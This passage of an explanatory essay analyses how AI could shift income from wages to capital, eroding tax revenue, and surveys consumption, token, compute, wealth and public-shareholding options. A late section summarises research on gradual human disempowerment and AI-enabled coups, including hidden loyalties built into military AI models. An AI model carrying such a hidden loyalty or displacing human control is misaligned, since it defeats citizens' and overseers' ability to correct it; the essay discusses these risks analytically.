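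The miners' strikes helped people outside mining because railway workers and dockers joined them and politicians offered concessions to workers in general. Samsung's deal covers only its own staff, who were divided over it. The largest union lost so many members after the talks that it reportedly no longer represents a majority of employees (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). But the deal did encourage other unions. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that by July, unions in the country's car and heavy industries were also demanding a share of profits, and some wanted protection against AI. Most of those workers cannot disrupt the supply of AI, so their leverage will depend on how much their own employers still need them.

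## Why government revenue falls when income moves away from wages

Governments collect much of their revenue from taxes on wages. They also tax profits, but usually at lower rates and with more difficulty. So if AI moves income from workers to business owners, a government can lose revenue even if the country's total income stays the same.

### Where revenue comes from

The table shows where tax revenue came from in 2023 in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and in the US. The figures are from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and cover all levels of government.

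| Source of tax revenue | OECD average | US |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' income, including capital gains | 23.7% | 40.0% |
| Social security contributions (payroll taxes) | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Company profits | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Consumption | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Property | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The US relies unusually heavily on taxing individuals' incomes, partly because it has no value-added tax (VAT), the general consumption tax that most other rich countries use. A VAT gives revenue some protection when income moves away from wages, because it taxes spending from wages and dividends equally. But people who live off capital tend to save much of their income, and a VAT raises nothing from savings until somebody spends them.

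The US federal government is even more exposed. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of its revenue in 2024, as Price and Suresh (2026) note in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Individuals also pay income tax on dividends, share sales and the profits of many small firms, so Price and Suresh overstate the dependence on wages when they describe both taxes as coming from labour income.

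### Why wages are easier to tax than profits

Employers withhold tax from every pay packet and report the amount to the tax office. Companies and shareholders can often lower their tax by delaying income until a later year or moving it to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which a nurse can't do with her salary.

Companies pay tax only on what remains after deductions, and the deductions for AI equipment are generous. A 2025 US law restored full expensing, which lets a company deduct the entire cost of equipment in the year it buys it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Suppose a company pays $100 for chips that bring in $110 a year later, exactly the 10% return its investors require. At the 21% corporate rate, the deduction saves the company $21 now, and it owes $23.10 in tax next year. If it earns 10% on the $21, it will have exactly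 enough to pay that tax, so the investment bears no tax overall. Only earnings above the required return, which economists call rent, bear the full 21%.

In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo showed that the US tax code favoured investment in capital over employment. It still does. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the effective tax rate on investment that just covers its costs is about 6% for new equipment and around 21% for commercial buildings (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone, before any income tax. The Congressional Research Service finds that effective rates are lowest on intangible assets, such as the results of research, and next lowest on equipment, the two kinds of asset that largely make up AI.

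Shareholders, such as Anthropic's founders, owe no US income tax on the rise in their shares' value until they sell. If they keep the shares until they die, their heirs can treat the value at that date as the purchase price, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier rise.

Companies can also choose where some of their profit appears. A multinational can have a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its software and charge the other subsidiaries for using it. Ireland, where many multinationals book profits, gets 21.5% of its tax revenue from companies, nearly twice the OECD average.

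Dynan and colleagues combine these effects into one tax rate for the income that AI would bring to capital owners. They assume half of it will be ordinary returns on new investment, taxed at about 10%. The other half will be rents and income from existing assets, taxed at about 28%, including shareholders' tax on their gains. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. By comparison, the best-paid fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in federal taxes.

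The 15% figure depends heavily on the even split. If nearly all the income were rent, as much of Nvidia's profit seems to be, the rate would be close to 28% and the government might lose nothing. Price and Suresh are less optimistic, and estimate that if a few AI companies kept as profit most of the wages they replaced, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour.

### What a shift from wages to profits costs

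Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. The government takes 30% of wages and 10% of profits, so it collects 18 + 4 = 22. If 20 then moves from wages to profits, the government collects 12 + 6 = 18. Output would have to grow by about 22% to bring revenue back to 22.

With these rates, each percentage-point fall in the labour share costs the government 0.2% of output. With Dynan and colleagues' rates of 25.9% and 15%, it costs about 0.11%. One percent of US national income is about $300 billion, so at those rates a one-point shift would cost the federal government about $33 billion a year, less than 2% of the 2026 deficit.

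The loss of revenue also depends on whose wages disappear. Income tax takes a larger share from high earners, so replacing a lawyer on $200,000 costs the government far more than replacing four people on $50,000. Price and Suresh expect AI to reduce revenue sharply because well-paid office jobs supply so much of it.

### The most that labour taxes can raise

A government could respond to a falling labour share by taxing wages more, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that limit in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In their model, people work less when tax takes more of their pay. The amount of work is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε, where τ is the tax rate on wages and ε measures how strongly people respond to it. If ε is 0.5, a 10% tax reduces work by about 5%.

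Output falls by less than work does, because the machines are still there. In the model it is proportional to work raised to the power s. Revenue is τ × s × output, so it rises and falls with

τ × (1 − τ)^(εs)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the tax rate that raises the most money, 1/(1 + εs). Multiplying this by the labour share gives the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of output:

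s/(1 + εs)

| Labour share (ε = 0.5) | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 28.6% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

US taxes raise about 25% of output in total. Labour taxes alone could not raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29%, even at the rate that collects the most revenue. A higher rate would take a larger share of output, but people would work so much less that the government would collect fewer dollars.

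No government is likely to tax wages at 87.5%. If voters would accept at most 50%, labour taxes alone could raise 25% of output only while workers received at least half of it. The US labour share is 53% of business output, which is close to that threshold but far above the one for an 87.5% tax rate.

The formula assumes competitive markets, one flat tax rate, an unchanged consumption tax and an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. It also holds capital fixed, which probably overstates how much the government could raise, because companies would eventually invest less if people worked less. If capital shrank in proportion to work, the maximum would be s/(1 + ε), and labour taxes would fall short of 25% once the labour share dropped below 37.5%.

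Government revenue could still grow while shrinking as a share of output. If output grew tenfold, 9.5% of it would be almost four times what the US raises today. Korinek and Lockwood accept that wages might rise in absolute terms, but they expect governments to want other revenue anyway, because people also care about how far they fall behind the rich.

### What could make up the loss

Taxes on capital have made up for a falling labour share before. By Joel Prakken's measure, US workers' share of income fell by eight percentage points between 2000 and 2022, yet total US tax revenue only fell from 28.3% of GDP to 28.0%, according to the OECD. This supports the argument in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, that the tax base would erode only if the share fell dramatically and for many years. ITIF thinks this is very unlikely because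 displaced workers will find other jobs. That is a reasonable forecast for AI that takes over some jobs, but it wouldn't hold under full automation.

Revenue from capital is also less steady than revenue from wages. US tax revenue dropped to 25.6% of GDP in 2023, partly because revenue in 2022 had included tax on an exceptional year of share sales. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) lists a possible 20% fall in US share prices, set off by AI companies, among the risks to public debt.

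Local governments can gain from property tax on data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has many of them, was able to lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly as a result, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

Faster growth raises government revenue, but by less when income shifts from wages to capital. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to US federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

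If AI is cheap, there may be little profit to tax. Price and Suresh warn that widely available AI could undercut many existing firms and push down prices, which would lower the dollar value of everything the government taxes. Revenue suffers mainly if total spending falls, because whatever customers save and then spend on something else becomes somebody else's taxable income.

AI could also make public services cheaper, for example by handling benefit claims. But the government would save less than the salaries it cuts, because it would also lose the tax its staff pay on them. Replacing a clerk who earns $60,000 and pays $18,000 in tax saves $42,000, minus the cost of the AI. In health care, cheaper treatment would reduce spending, but longer lives would raise pension costs.

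### The cost of helping displaced workers

When a worker loses her job, the government collects less tax and pays unemployment benefits. Suppose she earned $60,000 and paid $18,000 in tax, and her employer now keeps the $60,000 as profit and pays 10% tax on it. Revenue falls by $12,000. US unemployment benefits typically replace about half of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap. Without the cap, she would receive $15,000, so the budget would be $27,000 worse off in the first year. If she soon finds a similar job, the government comes out ahead because it taxes both her new wage and her old employer's extra profit.

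Permanent support for everyone would cost far more. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Even more modest support could use up the gains from growth. According to an earlier Yale Budget Lab report, described in Fortune (2026), AI would reverse the rise in US debt only if the government gave no support to the workers AI displaces.

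### Budget forecasts

The official US forecast, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion in 2026 and federal debt of 120% of GDP in 2036. From 2027 to 2036, the CBO expects revenue of 17.7% of GDP and spending of 23.8%, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

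Dynan and colleagues added larger AI effects to the CBO's 30-year projections, assuming no change in policy. Federal debt is now about 101% of GDP.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | none | 175% |
| Everyone gains in proportion to income | 16% | 136% |
| Only the top fifth gain, from both wages and capital | 16% | 126% |
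| Productivity boost twice as large, all gains go to capital owners in the top fifth | 35% | 126% |
| Same boost, but the top fifth gain from both wages and capital | 35% | 81% |

Debt is lower in the second AI scenario than in the first because high earners pay higher tax rates. In the last two rows, debt ends up 45 percentage points higher when all the gains go to capital, which shows how much the taxation of capital matters. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes the paper as showing that debt falls most when income moves from labour to capital. That is misleading because debt reaches the same 126% in the capital scenario only with twice the productivity boost.

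In the first AI scenario, debt is 39 percentage points lower than the CBO projects, but only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. Governments have rarely let spending fall relative to GDP for long, so much of the reduction in debt may never happen. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI than the CBO does. But he expects politicians to respond to the disruption, which would cost money. The IMF similarly says that growth from AI would improve public finances as long as spending rises more slowly than revenue.

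No loss of revenue from AI is visible yet. Average tax revenue in the OECD reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024. Personal income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social security contributions rose in 26. In the US, the CBO's June 2024 forecast of federal revenue for the 2025 fiscal year was 6% too low, or roughly $300 billion, partly because of new import duties. With errors of that size, a $33 billion loss from a one-point fall in the labour share would be very hard to detect. These figures also predate the AI agents of 2026.

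### When the AI's owner is abroad

Countries that buy their AI from foreign companies could lose more tax revenue. If a British insurer replaces claims handlers with an American AI model, Britain loses the tax on the handlers' wages. The insurer deducts what it pays for the model from its taxable profit, so Britain can tax only the extra profit the insurer keeps.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a country with 2,000 simulated households. In the model, a foreign company charges more for AI than the AI costs to provide, and takes the difference as a licence fee. The fee comes to about 13% of the country's output, and the tax on company profits covers almost none of it. In the earlier example, if 13 of the 60 in profits left the country untaxed, revenue would be 16.7 instead of 18. Output would then have to grow by 32% instead of 22% to return revenue to its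 original level.

When the owner lives in the country, ordinary income and wealth taxes can still apply to the rent. The main problem is then domestic inequality. The Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.60 in this version of the model, compared with 0.54 when the owner is foreign and the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere.

The foreign owner also uses its rent to buy local companies and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. This result is extreme because the model has no trade in goods, so the owner has nothing else in the country to buy. If it could spend the rent on British exports instead, it would end up with a smaller share of Britain's capital.

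Wossnig assumes the size of the rent rather than estimating it. He thinks 13% is cautious, since AI companies could charge more as customers come to depend on them. In one version, the rent doubles to a quarter of output. But competition could make the rent much smaller, and a British firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays no licence fee abroad.

Some of the revenue Britain loses would go to the government of the AI company's home country. The US can tax the profits of American developers, their shareholders' gains and their engineers' salaries, while Britain would still have to support the claims handlers who lost their jobs.

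## What governments could tax or own instead

If taxes on wages no longer raise enough, governments can tax what people spend, what they own, what companies earn or the machines that do the work. They can also own part of the AI industry and use the returns.

| Option | Who mainly pays | What it discourages | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Anyone who spends, including from old savings | Buying things instead of making or doing them at home | Spending abroad or through a company |
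| Land tax | Whoever owns the land when the tax is announced | Almost nothing | Disputing the valuation |
| Tax on company profits | Shareholders, and workers if investment falls | Investment, unless companies can deduct its cost at once | Booking profits in a low-tax country |
| Wealth tax | Owners of large fortunes | Saving | Emigrating, or undervaluing private companies |
| Robot tax | Firms that automate, and their customers | Automation, whether useful or wasteful | Using machines that don't meet the legal definition |
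| Compute tax | Data-centre owners and AI users | Building data centres | Building them abroad |
| Token tax | AI users | Using AI | Running an open-weight model privately |
| Public shareholding | Taxpayers if the state buys shares, existing owners if it takes them | Little if the state pays the market price | Borrowing instead of issuing shares, if the state takes a cut of new ones |

### Taxing what people spend

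A consumption tax applies to spending from any source, including wealth people already have. Suppose a woman has $100 in savings when her government introduces a 25% VAT. Her $100 now buys $80 worth of goods, as it would if the government had taken 20% of her savings. If she waits a year and earns 5% interest, her $105 buys $84 worth, so she still gets 5% more for waiting. A 20% tax on interest would cut that gain to 4%.

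This is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption to taxing the ordinary return on capital. They recommend a consumption tax as the main source of revenue for a first stage, when AI does much of the work but people are still the main consumers. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace every existing US tax.

Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a VAT alone takes a larger share of their income. Equal cash payments can reverse this. If everyone receives $10,000, a person who buys $20,000 worth of goods at a 25% tax rate pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead.

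The bigger weakness, for anyone worried about power, is that the tax does not apply to wealth until somebody spends it. A founder worth $20 billion who spends $20 million a year on herself would pay $5 million, or 0.025% of her fortune. She could use the rest to control companies or fund election campaigns.

### Why business use might be exempt

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription, but not AI that businesses use to produce something else. Suppose an insurer can process a claim with AI for $10 or with a person for $10.50. A 10% tax on the AI raises its cost to $11, so the insurer uses the person. Processing the claim then costs 50 cents more than it had to, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxes the insurance policy instead, the insurer chooses the cheaper method and the government still collects the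 tax. A VAT already works this way, because businesses can reclaim the tax on what they buy.

This argument assumes that the government will compensate workers who lose their jobs. If it won't, a tax on business use may be better than nothing. Korinek himself, writing with Joseph Stiglitz, has argued that such taxes can steer companies towards technology that helps workers, although he expects this to stop working once labour has lost most of its value.

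Some automation is also wasteful, such as when an employer replaces a worker paid $30 an hour with a machine that costs $25 an hour, even though the worker's labour is worth only $20 an hour elsewhere. A tax of $6 an hour on the machine would prevent that, but the same tax would also stop an employer from replacing a $20 worker with a $17 machine, which would have been worth doing.

Robots are hard to define in law. South Korea's "robot tax" was really a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

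Tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are easier to count. AI companies already meter them to bill large customers, according to an opinion piece in The American Prospect. But the amount of work a token represents can vary. If the tax is a set amount per token, a developer can lower its bill by redesigning its model so that each token covers more text. If the tax is a percentage of the price, revenue falls with the price unless usage grows as quickly.

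Compute and robots are capital, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave them untaxed in the first stage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses an alternative in which countries cap total compute and robots, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds among citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax because they would have to pay before building. But countries would have to agree on a cap and monitor one another.

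### Taxing rents without stopping investment

A tax on the value of undeveloped land does not reduce the amount of land, and owners cannot move their land to a country with lower taxes. But less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, including land, according to Trammell and Patel, cited by Growiec and colleagues. Land taxes could therefore replace only a small part of the revenue from taxes on wages.

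The rents of AI and chip companies could be much larger. In theory, a government could take nearly all of a rent without changing what a company does, because the company would have invested for a smaller return. Norway comes fairly close with oil. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% but lets them deduct their investment quickly, and they keep drilling. Rents from AI may be harder to tax than rents from an oilfield, because a company can transfer the rights to an AI model to a subsidiary abroad.

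It is also hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. Suppose ten investors each put $1 billion into an AI start-up. Nine lose everything and one gets back $12 billion. The winner's $11 billion profit looks like rent, but the ten investors together made only 20%. If the government taxes the winner's profit at 50% and gives the losers nothing, the group loses $3.5 billion. Investors who expected this would not have invested. Korinek and Lockwood note that a pure tax on rents would have to treat losses and gains alike, which governments find difficult.

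An annual wealth tax is a poor way to tax rents. A 2% tax takes half the return on a bond that earns 4%, but only a tenth of the return on an AI company stake that earns 20%. Private companies are also hard to value. A tax on Anthropic's owners in the autumn of 2026, based on the company's valuation a year earlier, would have missed most of their wealth. But unlike a consumption tax, a wealth tax applies to fortunes that nobody spends.

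### Whether taxing capital lowers wages

The standard objection to capital taxes is that workers end up paying them. Suppose investors can earn 6% after tax abroad. If a country taxes the return on investment at 25%, a project there has to earn 8% before tax to compete. Companies drop projects that would have earned between 6% and 8%, so workers have less equipment, produce less and earn less.

There is good evidence that workers bear part of the taxes on businesses. The economists Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch compared German municipalities that changed their business tax at different times, and found in 2018 that workers bore about half of the tax through lower wages. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear a quarter of the federal corporate tax. Both figures apply to an economy in which most capital makes workers more productive.

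The objection is weaker when the tax falls on rent, because companies then invest as much as before. It also weakens as capital gets better at replacing people, but it doesn't disappear. In the earlier example with ten times as much capital, the wage rose from $60 to $146 when the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, and to $112 when it was 2. The objection would no longer apply only if more capital stopped raising wages, as in Restrepo's model of full automation. Even then, taxing capital would slow its growth, leaving less to tax later.

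### Where the 4% rate comes from

That trade-off determines the tax rate in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. In that stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, control nearly all capital and reinvest most of what it produces. People consume too little for a consumption tax to raise much, so the government has to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to take later.

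Suppose the government takes a share τ of AI capital every year and gives it to people to consume. After t years, the capital has been through t rounds of tax, so people's consumption is proportional to

τ × (1 − τ)^t

The model assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that people value each year's satisfaction β times as much as the previous year's. Adding up all future years gives

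ln τ/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

This is highest when τ = 1 − β. Economists often assume that people value next year about 4% less than this year, so β is 0.96 and the best tax rate is 4%.

The 4% applies to the whole stock of AI capital, not just to profit. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, the tax is $4.80, or 24% of the return. The best rate also depends heavily on the assumption that the value people get from consumption rises with its logarithm. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the best rate with the same 20% growth is about 11%, which takes nearly two-thirds of the return. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about the problem than for setting a rate in law. It also assumes that AI systems controlling almost the entire economy would pay the tax.

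### Two models with different answers

Growiec and colleagues view consumption and token taxes less favourably. Their model separates AI software, which anyone with the hardware can copy, from physical capital such as compute and robots. Software becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero. If automation is partial, the income goes to physical capital and to people who do the remaining tasks, but if it is full, all of it eventually goes to physical capital.

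They tested each policy in both cases. A token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, but eventually almost nothing would be left to tax. A capital tax that pays for a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) reduces inequality in both cases. So does universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital. A consumption tax helps less because it applies equally to income from capital and from work.

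This conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood less than it seems. Growiec and colleagues do not model how taxes affect saving, so they leave out the main harm that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid. They also treat a token tax as a tax on software alone, but the price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so the tax would fall partly on income from compute.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, start from the fact that people build AI. These engineers and researchers could work elsewhere, so other employers have to match what AI companies pay them. Workers whom AI can replace earn only what the AI would cost. The table applies the paper's equations to an economy with equal numbers of both groups, each earning $50 when firms first adopt AI.

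| AI productivity (1 = first adoption) | Pay of replaceable worker | Pay of AI builder | Tax on builders that restores the other group to $50 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $25 | $100 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | $17 | $150 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | $12.50 | $200 | 19% | 47% |

The tax rate needed to protect replaceable workers from a loss rises at first, then falls because the builders' pay grows so much. If the goal is instead to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising.

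If one company controls AI, a government could tax its profits instead, but in Jackson and Kanik's simulation those profits cover the replaceable workers' losses only once AI is about six times as productive as when it was first adopted. That fits 2026 quite well, when the leading developers are losing money and their engineers are very well paid. Jackson and Kanik say the same reasoning applies to other scarce inputs, so a government could also tax the owners of compute or land.

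The model makes taxing the builders look easier than it would be. It assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax and cannot move to another country. The required rates would also be higher if replaceable workers greatly outnumbered builders, as seems likely.

### Tax competition between countries

A government that acts alone in taxing mobile capital may lose both the capital and the revenue. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to limit this by setting a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. If a company paid only 5% in a tax haven, its home country could collect the other 10%. If the home country didn't collect it, other countries where the company operated could. A second part of the agreement would have given countries with many customers the right to tax more of the largest companies' profits, but it never took effect.

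President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the US. Congress had never put it into law, so American tax rates didn't change. The declaration mattered more to other governments, which faced US retaliation if they collected the missing tax from American companies. In June 2025, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt US-based companies from these top-up taxes, and a much larger group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Ireland can still charge 15% on profits that an American AI company books in Ireland. But if the company books them in a tax haven, Germany can't collect the difference. The US collects its own, somewhat lower minimum tax on those profits.

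The US can also pressure countries that tax sales. Canada dropped a 3% tax on large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

Israel's Finance Ministry has advised against any special tax on AI because it might drive investment away, according to Wrobel's *Finance Ministry eyes new taxes as AI threatens jobs and state revenues*. The ministry proposes taxing undeveloped land and capital gains more heavily, and charging VAT on digital services from abroad. Taxing land and digital services is sensible for a small country, since a multinational can't take the land or its customers with it if it leaves. Taxing capital gains is riskier, because founders can leave before they sell.

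### Proposals from companies and legislators

The taxes OpenAI suggested in April 2026 included higher ones on corporate income, the capital gains of the rich and "sustained AI-driven returns", Fortune (2026) reports. A tax on profits would cost OpenAI little while it is making losses. The company also proposed a public wealth fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would invest in AI and distribute the returns to citizens, according to The Next Web (2026).

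Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and to add more as it grows, according to Blaze Media's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026). At the offer price, 5% was worth about $75 billion, or roughly $220 per American. But the company might give the money to charities or particular groups rather than to everyone, and it can still change the plan.

Three House Democrats introduced a token tax in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay a percentage of either the value of the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever raised more. A company that used an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax for that model, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. The rates would start at 2%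 of token value and 3% of revenue, and rise if unemployment went above 5%, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year, so a 3% tax would raise about $3.2 billion from them. That is a tenth of what the federal government might lose if the labour share fell by one percentage point. The bill also taxes business use, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against. Its sponsors want to tax business use to cancel out the tax advantage of replacing workers.

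Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the bill's sovereign wealth fund could pay every American just over $1,000 a year. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) also favours a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI.

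A surprise tax on existing shares cannot discourage investments that people have already made, but it may lead investors to expect another such tax. Sanders's bill would also tax shares that companies issue later, according to the text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. This would stop a company from shrinking the public's stake by issuing more shares. But it would also make the tax recurring, because a company that sold new shares to pay for a data centre would owe some shares to the fund. Companies would probably borrow more to avoid this.

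None of these federal proposals is law, and the bills will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. A future Congress could pass an AI tax more easily than many other AI laws, since the Senate can approve tax measures by a simple majority. States have moved faster. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax directly on data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. Electricity use is easy to meter, but a company can avoid a state tax by opening its data centre in another state.

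### What funds, capital grants and cash give citizens

A cash payment, a public fund and a grant of capital could each give a person $1,000 a year, but some are easier to take away than others. A legislature can cut a cash payment in any budget, or let it fall behind as the economy grows. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for this.

Norway's oil fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each resident, but Norwegians have no personal shares in it and can't withdraw money from it. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which pays for about a quarter of its budget. Elections give Norwegians influence over how the government uses the money. The fund invests only abroad and usually holds small stakes, so it gives Norway income from other countries' AI companies but very little control over them.

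Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor halved the dividend to about $1,000. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents have no automatic right to the full amount. Larger dividends became a major issue in the next election for governor, and the candidate who promised them won, but the 2025 dividend was again $1,000. The dividend gives Alaskans a strong reason to care how the state manages the fund, but they can't enforce their claim in court.

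Universal basic capital could give people a stronger claim, because each person would own a stake that the government could remove only by confiscating property. The stake would also grow with the capital behind it. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. But a ban on sales would also prevent someone who needs money for an operation from selling their stake to pay for it.

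A fund can also buy shares at the market price, which takes nothing from existing owners. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, because the shares gain most if AI takes over a lot of work, which is when tax revenue from wages would fall. But the fund has to buy early. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have cost about $9 billion in September 2025, and up to $75 billion at the offer price 14 months later.

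Shares give the public control only if they carry enough votes. Sanders's fund would hold voting shares, and a seven-member commission could use them to block company decisions. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would gain some influence over AI through the people they elect, but a president with a supportive Senate might gain much more.

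## Whether governments still answer to citizens whose work they do not need

A basic income or a share in a public fund is only as secure as the government behind it. Several writers on AI think governments could lose their reasons for looking after people. In their view, rulers shared power with ordinary people because they needed people to pay taxes, work and fight. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, and machines do most of the work and the fighting, a government can keep its revenue, its economy and its army without most of its citizens. It would then have less reason to listen to those citizens, and they would have less leverage over it.

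This argument could be wrong if rulers shared power for other reasons, if AI does not replace people in all their roles as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, or if rights that people won by being useful last even when people are no longer useful.

### Drift, neglect and coups

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. In this scenario, companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that don't, and states adopt AI for fear of falling behind other states. Each step may look sensible because it cuts crime or speeds up the benefits office. But institutions serve people partly because they are made up of people. An official can bend a rule, a police officer can refuse an order, and security forces may turn against a government that treats its population too badly. AI might also draft laws so complicated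 that only other AI systems can follow them. People could keep voting, and even get richer, while elections decided less and less, and eventually politicians would lose control too.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect powerful people to keep control, at least for a while, and to stop investing in everyone else. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and companies offer good pay because staff can leave. If AI earns the money instead of workers, neither expense pays for itself. Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which live mainly off an asset such as oil. They think AI could be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs.

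*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could use AI to seize power deliberately. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts, or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a coup. Any of these could happen while most people still had jobs, because a coup requires control of the army and a few key offices, not the whole economy. Preventing a coup also takes different measures from preventing a government from neglecting its citizens, for instance by not funding schools. Inspecting military AI for hidden loyalties might stop a coup, and giving citizens shares in AI companies might prevent neglect, but neither measure would do much about the other problem.

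The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) calls the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI might equally bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

### What oil states show about taxes and democracy

Medieval English kings called parliaments largely because they needed money that their subjects might refuse to pay. If taxation led to representation in this way, governments with income other than taxes should be less democratic. Oil states are an obvious test of this. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, rulers became less accountable to merchants once they had oil revenue.

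*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether a country's oil exports predicted its score on a 10-point democracy scale five years later. It used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for factors including income, religion and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little rent.

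The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross calculated the effect of finding an oilfield worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. The country would lose 0.93 points on the scale if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Taxes seem to explain only a small part of the link between oil and undemocratic government. When Ross accounted for how far each government relied on taxing incomes, profits and sales, the effect of oil shrank by 17%. Oil money may also have paid for patronage and armies. More seriously, the effect was no longer statistically significant when he accounted for each country's permanent characteristics. Oil states may therefore be undemocratic because of something else in their history.

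Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They followed countries over time and found no sign that income from oil or minerals made them less democratic. Of 53 countries that depended on such resources, only eight showed the expected pattern.

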